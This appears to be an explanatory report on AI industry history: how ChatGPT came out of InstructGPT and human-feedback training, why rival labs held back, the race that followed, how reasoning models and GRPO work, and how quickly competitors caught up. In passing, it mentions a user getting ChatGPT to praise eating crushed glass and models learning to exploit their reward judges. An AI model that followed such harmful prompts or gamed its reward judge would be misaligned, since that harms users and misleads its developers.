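OpenAI made much the same argument for ChatGPT three months later, but BlenderBot 3 never became nearly as popular. Meta restricted it to one country, trained it largely for open-ended chat, and did not use reinforcement learning. Any of these could explain the difference, and nobody seems to have tested which did.

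Meta's Galactica was a model for scientific text, not a chatbot. *Galactica* (2022) reports that the model scored 68.2% on a test of recalling equations, against 49.0% for the latest GPT-3. It also solved 20.4% of a set of mathematics problems, against 8.8% for Google's much larger PaLM. Meta advertised it as able to summarise papers and write encyclopedia articles, but users quickly found that it also wrote convincing nonsense, some of it offensive. Meta withdrew the public demonstration on 17 November 2022, after three days, but left the code available, as The Conversation notes.

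Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta, later told VentureBeat that the company removed the Galactica demonstration so that nobody would be misled into relying on it. She said Galactica made things up less often than other models did, but that people had expected a product and got a research project. ChatGPT, which came out less than two weeks after the removal, also made things up, but its users were far more forgiving. Expectations probably explain part of this, since an invented citation is a much more serious failure in a tool for scientists than in a free chatbot that comes with warnings.

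### How OpenAI got to ChatGPT

OpenAI's path to a public chatbot began with its API, a paid interface that let software developers use GPT-3 from 2020. OpenAI earned money from the API and learned from it what people wanted from a language model. Most wanted help with writing, brainstorming and open questions, which standard academic tests hardly covered.

The method for acting on this came from outside the language-model field. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a paper in which people compared short clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and a network learned from the comparisons what the people were looking for. Amodei and Jan Leike were co-authors. Leike worked at DeepMind at the time, and by 2022 he was one of the leaders of OpenAI's InstructGPT team. This shared origin is a large part of why OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all had chatbots trained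 on human feedback in 2022.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used prompts that customers had typed into the API's test page and some that their contractors wrote. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers to about 13,000 prompts, then used about 33,000 prompts for the ranking stage and about 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

Contractors preferred even a small InstructGPT model to the full-size GPT-3, but a comparison with work by Google and BigScience shows OpenAI's advantage more clearly. Both groups had tried to make models follow instructions by training them on academic language tests rewritten as instructions. Ouyang and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3 on each group's collection, then compared these versions and InstructGPT with an earlier stage of their own model, which had only learned to imitate good answers. InstructGPT beat the earlier model 73% of the time,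 while the versions trained on the Google and BigScience collections beat it 30% and 27% of the time. The test prompts came from OpenAI's own customers, which favoured InstructGPT, but those customers were also the people a commercial assistant had to please. When a task required using only a supplied text, InstructGPT added invented information in 21% of answers, about half GPT-3's rate.

Building ChatGPT required only modest changes to the InstructGPT method. OpenAI (2022) took a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training early that year and had people write conversations, playing both user and assistant. It mixed these with the InstructGPT data, rewritten as dialogue, and repeated the ranking and reinforcement learning. In the launch post, OpenAI illustrates the improvement with a question about Christopher Columbus arriving in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT's answer was about how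 excited he was to be there, while ChatGPT's included the fact that he had died in 1506.

OpenAI offered ChatGPT as a free "research preview" to collect feedback and learn about its strengths and weaknesses. In its post, OpenAI warned that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers, guessed what users meant when it should have asked, and occasionally followed harmful instructions. OpenAI therefore released ChatGPT knowing that it had the kind of faults that had led DeepMind to hold Sparrow back. One early user got ChatGPT to write a story about the health benefits of eating crushed glass. OpenAI gave no rate of rule-breaking to compare with Sparrow's 8%, so it is impossible to say which system was safer.

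Nobody at OpenAI seems to have expected ChatGPT to become so popular. Sam Altman described it on launch day as "very much a research release" (VentureBeat). Willison (2023) quotes an account in which some employees, including people who worked on safety, did not notice the launch, and others bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but it reached a million users within five days.

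This makes it less likely that OpenAI won because it alone foresaw the demand. In 2020, at Google, Shazeer had made a far bolder prediction about chatbots than anyone in OpenAI's betting pool did. But OpenAI had a policy of releasing systems early and learning from their use, and it had little existing business to damage if one of them went wrong.

### How soon another company would have done it

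Character.AI is the best evidence that the public would not have waited long for a chatbot if OpenAI had finished ChatGPT but kept it private, because it released one before ChatGPT came out. Maginative's *Character.AI Cofounders Return to Google* reports that Character.AI's public beta opened in September 2022 and logged hundreds of thousands of interactions within weeks. It let people talk to invented characters, so it was more entertainment than assistant, but two of the people Google had refused needed only about a year to release it on their own.

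Claude already existed too, and Google had begun letting some people try LaMDA. On the day ChatGPT launched, The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* described LaMDA as rolling out in a test environment.

Rivals' actions after the launch are much weaker evidence. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT appeared, and Anthropic released Claude in March. Those dates show how fast the two companies could move once a competitor had removed their reasons for waiting. Before ChatGPT, Google had gone almost three years without a general release since announcing Meena, and Anthropic was waiting because nobody else had started.

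The labs also had some of their reasons for caution in common, so the existence of several capable companies did not make a public release nearly certain. They all remembered Tay, and two weeks before ChatGPT they had all watched Meta withdraw Galactica. If ChatGPT had not followed, managers might have spent the next year citing Galactica whenever somebody proposed a public release.

Some company would probably have offered the public a general assistant about as good as ChatGPT within a year, most likely a start-up with little reputation to protect. It is harder to say when one would have become hugely popular, because developers could already build chatbots on InstructGPT through the API, and none had attracted anything like a million users in a week.

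The wait for a popular chatbot would have been longer if OpenAI had never existed. Claude's developers came largely from OpenAI, BlenderBot 3 started from a copy of GPT-3, and DeepMind's version of human-feedback training grew out of work it had done with OpenAI. Google's LaMDA depended on OpenAI least, but Google was the most reluctant to release its chatbot.

### What being first changed

The clearest effect was on rivals' schedules. ChatGPT reportedly set off a "code red" at Google (Fortune, 2023), which gave a team 100 days to build a competitor, Bard. Sissie Hsiao, the executive in charge, recalled that the company wanted "quality over speed, but fast", according to Quartz. Bard ran on LaMDA, so Google was hurrying to release a technology it already had. Bard's first public demonstration went badly, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 9% of its market value. Google's executives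 had feared roughly this kind of embarrassment, but by then they evidently considered waiting the greater risk.

Large investments also followed ChatGPT's launch. Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI within two months, in January 2023, and by the middle of 2024 Anthropic had raised more than $7 billion from investors that included Amazon and Google. Some of this would have happened anyway, as Microsoft had been investing in OpenAI since 2019. But ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users after two months, which gave investors more direct evidence of demand than any scaling law or test score could.

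OpenAI's being first may also have influenced how people get access to these models. OpenAI let people use GPT-3 and ChatGPT through its own servers and kept the parameters private, which allowed it to block some requests, update the models and collect prompts for training. If BlenderBot 3, whose parameters Meta had published, had been the first great success, other companies might have felt more pressure to publish theirs. But OpenAI deserves little of the credit or blame for companies keeping their models private. Google had made that choice before ChatGPT existed, and Shuster and colleagues complained that it had released neither the models nor the data for Meena and LaMDA.

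Galactica probably did more to change Meta's practice. When Meta introduced its next large model, Llama, in February 2023, researchers had to fill in a form to get it. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said this was because of the abuse the company had received over Galactica. Somebody leaked Llama's parameters about a week later, so the restriction achieved little.

Governments also began to pay attention to the risks. Perrigo credits ChatGPT with alerting regulators to dangers that Amodei had worried about for years. In July 2023 Amodei told a Senate hearing that AI systems capable of large-scale destruction could exist as soon as 2025. He might have given the same warning without ChatGPT, but senators would have had less reason to invite the head of a small company with a little-known product.

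### Would a quieter arrival have been safer?

We can only speculate about whether all this made the world safer or more dangerous. David Manheim, who studies risks from AI, has written a story about a world in which the people who first warned about advanced AI never influenced the field, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic never existed. Language models appear later, as a dull service that cloud companies sell to other businesses. Nobody trains them on human preferences, because that is expensive and the companies expect customers to deal with bad outputs themselves. When a model causes an accident, the companies add monitoring screens and carry on.

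In the story, chips keep improving during these quiet years, so there is a lot of unused computing power by the time companies notice that larger models work better. The companies then scale up within a few years, faster than in reality, and take safety seriously only when it may be too late. Manheim argues that a later start would not necessarily give people more time to prepare.

Manheim says that a story is not evidence. Much of its conclusion is built into the set-up, since removing the people who worried about safety naturally leaves less worry about it. The record of 2022 only partly fits the story. Human-feedback training did come from researchers at the kind of lab he leaves out. But Google, which wasn't founded to make AI safe, trained LaMDA to avoid unsafe replies and refused to release LaMDA's predecessor on grounds of safety and fairness. Fear of scandal alone seems to produce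 some caution, at least about offensive language, if not about the larger dangers Manheim has in mind.

The story also removes three companies and a whole movement, so it helps little with the smaller question of whether OpenAI should have released ChatGPT when it did. The opposing view is that the release started a harmful race. Amodei feared such a race before it began, and he compares AI companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

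Restraint is fragile in this situation because one release is enough to end it. In a hypothetical case where six companies each have a 90% chance of holding back for another six months, and decide independently, the chance that all six do so is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. Somebody else would probably have started the race before long, so it is hard to blame OpenAI for more than its timing.

In a 2026 podcast interview reported by NDTV, Amodei said of the decision to hold Claude back that "probably the world gained a few months". It can't have been many, because ChatGPT appeared about three months after Anthropic's decision. The world may have gained no time at all if OpenAI developed ChatGPT largely because somebody there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. One participant in an online discussion gave that theory a 30% chance, but offered no evidence beyond rumour.

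There is good evidence that a race followed ChatGPT. Google declared a code red, and Amodei himself said that Anthropic felt free to release Claude once the race had begun. The evidence that the race did harm is much weaker, because showing harm would require knowing what the labs would have done with the extra months they would have had without it. DeepMind and Anthropic were both testing the safety of their chatbots at the time, which suggests they would have used some of that time well. But OpenAI argued for releasing early on the grounds that users find problems the developers have missed, and a longer wait would have delayed those discoveries too.

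## How quickly rivals matched later advances

Since ChatGPT set off a race among AI companies, they have kept matching each other's models, which offers another test of how much progress depends on one lab. OpenAI introduced the reasoning model in September 2024, and rivals had their own versions within months, whereas the first replication of GPT-3 took 23 months. This speed fits the view that the original breakthrough was close to inevitable, but the rivals already knew what to aim for, as was true for most of the models that followed GPT-3.

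### Reasoning models

A reasoning model is an LLM trained to write out long working before it answers. Researchers had already found in 2022 that models do better on hard problems when prompted to show their working, either with worked solutions or just the words "Let's think step by step". OpenAI's advance was to use reinforcement learning to train a model to reason at length. When it released o1-preview, it reported that results improved with both more of this training and more time to reason. It did not publish the details of its method, and it hid most of the model's working from users.

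Google released an experimental thinking version of its Gemini model in December 2024. Two Chinese companies followed in the same week of January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, and Moonshot announced its own, Kimi k1.5.

DeepSeek explained its method in detail. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from a pretrained model and gave it problems with answers that a program could check. For each problem, the model wrote 16 solutions. A right answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0 (there was a separate reward for using the required format). The program then compared each reward r with the others in its group:

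advantage = (r − average of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right solution gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The program then makes the steps in the right solutions more likely and the steps in the wrong ones less likely. DeepSeek calls this algorithm GRPO.

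DeepSeek trained the first version, R1-Zero, without showing it how to solve problems. Over 10,400 training steps, with 32 problems in each, R1-Zero produced about 5.3 million attempted solutions. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its written reasoning grew much longer. It also mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek added a few thousand readable examples and several more rounds of training to make R1, which scored 79.8%.

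Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 tests into a single score, which helps in comparing the labs. GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5 scores 150.

| Model | Developer | Released | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | OpenAI | Sep 2024 | 137 |
| o1 | OpenAI | Dec 2024 | 143 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | Feb 2025 | 142 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | Mar 2025 | 145 |
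| o3 | OpenAI | Apr 2025 | 147 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated version) | DeepSeek | May 2025 | 142 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | Nov 2025 | 146 |

(The scores are rounded because they shift slightly whenever Epoch AI recalculates the index.)

Google passed the full version of o1 in 98 days. DeepSeek's updated model came within a point of o1 after about five months, and Moonshot's came within two points of o3 after almost seven. DeepSeek's original R1 was probably a little weaker than o1. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares models on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. It finds that R1 was the first really capable reasoning model anyone could download, but that it did not fully catch up.

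Release dates are only a rough guide to what a lab could do. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho passes on a rumour that Anthropic rebuilt a reasoning model within about two weeks of the o1 announcement. If that is true, Anthropic then waited five months to release one. But OpenAI probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so its lead was longer than the dates suggest.

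### Whether anyone had started before o1

DeepSeek already had at least one important part of the method. In February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, it published GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, in a paper on mathematical problems. This is good evidence that its researchers were already using reinforcement learning to improve mathematical ability, but it does not show that they were planning to train a large model to think for thousands of words at a time.

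The choice of GRPO may not have mattered much. Guo and colleagues compared it with PPO, the older method OpenAI used for InstructGPT, on a smaller model. PPO did much worse with its usual settings but came close to GRPO after careful tuning. A lab without GRPO could therefore have used PPO to build a similar model, at a higher cost.

With so much of the method public, it is a little surprising that nobody released a reasoning model in 2023. One plausible reason is that this kind of training needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being right, all 16 will fail

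0.99¹⁶ ≈ 85%

of the time, and the program learns nothing from them about how to solve the problem. At R1-Zero's starting rate of 15.6%, that happens only about 7% of the time. (Real problems vary in difficulty, so these figures are illustrative.) DeepSeek's starting model had taken about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain, ten times as much as GPT-3. If better pretraining made the method practical, it would have done so for several labs at roughly the same time, and one of OpenAI's rivals might well have found it within a year or so.

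Of these advances, this is the best case for several labs discovering the same thing independently, but the evidence is weak because every rival released its model after OpenAI announced that the approach worked.

### How long a lead lasts

On the index, GPT-4 held first place for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then until June 2026. They held first place for a median of about seven weeks, and o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

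These figures count models rather than companies, so they make the leading company look easier to overtake than it was. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before the company's own o1 overtook it, and OpenAI led for 194 days in a row. It led again for 216 days from April 2025, as o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro succeeded one another. Google ended that run with Gemini 3 Pro, then lost the lead to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 about three weeks later.

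Many of the changes at the top were also too small to mean much. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. In seven weeks that is

14 × 7/52 ≈ 1.9 points

which is less than the uncertainty in most of the scores. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, however small.

A more useful way to measure OpenAI's importance is to see how far the frontier would fall back without its models. In October 2025, GPT-5 Pro led the strongest rivals, such as xAI's Grok 4, by about 3 points, or roughly three months of progress. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by only 0.3 points, or about a week. Losing OpenAI's models would therefore have set the frontier back only slightly on either date. However, this calculation doesn't remove what the rivals had learned from OpenAI.

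### Models that anyone can download

Open models, whose developers publish the parameters, are further behind. Most of the leading ones now come from Chinese companies with much less computing power than OpenAI, so their lag shows how quickly advances spread beyond the richest labs.

Epoch AI estimates that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Epoch uses a lenient test, counting an open model as having caught up with an earlier closed one unless the closed one is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model must have the higher score, the lag is six months. Six months is probably closer to the truth than four, because the average gap was 8 points and the frontier, at 14 points a year, takes about seven months to rise that far.

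The lag may be even longer. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to public tests, and closed labs sometimes don't release their best models.

Other comparisons give similar answers:

| Comparison | How far behind |
|---|---|
| Best open models, computer security (October 2026) | 6–7 months |
| Best open models, judging furniture assembly from photos (September 2026) | About 7 months |
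| GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, overall ability (June 2026) | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, computer security | 4–7 months |
| Best Chinese models, overall ability (average since 2023) | 7 months |

The first two figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, found GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. AISI, its British counterpart, found that the lag in computer security had narrowed from 6–10 months for earlier open models. The average for Chinese models is also from Epoch AI, which found that the gap had ranged from 4 to 14 months and that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American.

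### What followers get from the leader

Without a leader, the followers would lose several kinds of help.

The easiest thing for rivals to learn is that something works. Ho compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first had done it. His best example is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. DeepMind showed that it worked in late 2020, but at first described the design only in outline. Within seven months, a small academic team had built its own version, RoseTTAFold. It scored about 80% on the main accuracy measure, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and Ho estimates that it took around half the training compute.

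OpenAI's o1 gave rivals a similar hint, that reinforcement learning was worth a large investment, but they still had to work out how to score the model's answers. An obvious option was to train a second network as the judge, as in human-feedback training. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek avoided this for reasoning problems because they had seen models learn to exploit such judges. DeepSeek therefore did some original research, but on a question that OpenAI had made much narrower.

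Staff also carry knowledge between labs when they change jobs. OpenAI itself began by recruiting this way, and Elon Musk testified in 2026 that Larry Page, one of Google's founders, never spoke to him again after he recruited Ilya Sutskever from Google. Ho points out that people move in both directions between richer and poorer labs, so these moves don't always help the lab that is behind. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after allowing for the cost of living, and most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Job changes therefore probably do more to keep American labs level with each other than to help Chinese labs catch up.

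A follower can also train its model on the answers of a rival's model. People call this distillation, although the word originally meant training on all the probabilities a model gives, not just the text it produces. It doesn't take much data. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples, or about 4 billion tokens, to pass R1's abilities on to smaller models. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the AIME test, close to R1's 79.8%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%.

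Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with Claude. It alleges that MiniMax had at least 10 million exchanges with the model, which Ho estimates could have produced 100 billion tokens. He guesses that distillation can cut a lab's computing costs severalfold, but not by enough to make up the tenfold difference between the richest labs and many of their followers. A lab that wants a good reasoning model probably still has to run reinforcement learning itself.

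Some copying happens by accident. Guo and colleagues say they did not deliberately train R1's starting model on OpenAI's output, but they found many answers from OpenAI's models in the web pages they collected. Anyone who gathers text from the web today is likely to collect such answers too, so recent models are probably not completely independent of OpenAI.

Musk's testimony shows that distillation isn't limited to China or to labs short of chips. OpenAI's lawyer asked him whether xAI, his own AI company, had ever distilled OpenAI's technology. According to TechRound, which cites the New York Times, he replied that AI companies generally distil one another and that xAI had "partly" done so. He later called it standard practice to use other AIs "to validate your AI", which could mean only testing it. The Decoder's *Elon Musk calls himself a fool for giving OpenAI $38 million* notes that it's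 still unclear how far xAI used OpenAI's models for training. xAI wasn't short of chips, since by Epoch AI's very rough estimates it used more than seven times as much compute for Grok 4 as OpenAI did for GPT-5.

If a company with that much computing power still found OpenAI's models useful, its progress is poor evidence of what it would have achieved without them. The calculation that removes OpenAI's models but leaves Grok 4 at 147 points would be poor evidence for the same reason.

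### Why 2020 was different

Today's leading labs can respond as soon as a rival shows something new. They have strong pretrained models, engineers who can run them on thousands of chips, and large budgets for experiments, which use most of their computing power. They have also seen scaling work several times. In early 2020 few companies had any of this, and even Google and DeepMind were not yet convinced that scaling would work.

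Reasoning models also needed fairly little extra compute from a lab that already had a good LLM. Ho assumes that the additional training for o1 used little compute compared with pretraining. GPT-3 differed because most of its compute went into pretraining, and a rival could not match it by improving a model it already had.

GPT-4 is therefore a better comparison, since it also required a much larger training run. Its rivals needed almost a year to pass it, although by 2023 they believed in scaling and had investors willing to pay for it. Open models followed a similar pattern on WeirdML, taking more than a year to reach GPT-4's level but only four months to produce a capable rival to o1-preview. Labs that still doubted scaling in 2020 would probably have been slower. However, the GPT-4 comparison may exaggerate the difficulty of catching up, because OpenAI kept GPT-4's design secret, while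 the GPT-3 paper described that model's size and training in detail.

Even now, many labs can match an advance, but few have made the largest ones first. Ho credits OpenAI and Google with modern transformer-based LLMs, scaling laws (though Baidu deserves some credit for those) and reasoning models. He thinks the companies with the most computing power are most likely to find the next big improvement, because they can run more experiments. Several companies now have that much computing power, so losing OpenAI today would probably delay the next discovery less than losing it in 2019 would have delayed GPT-3.
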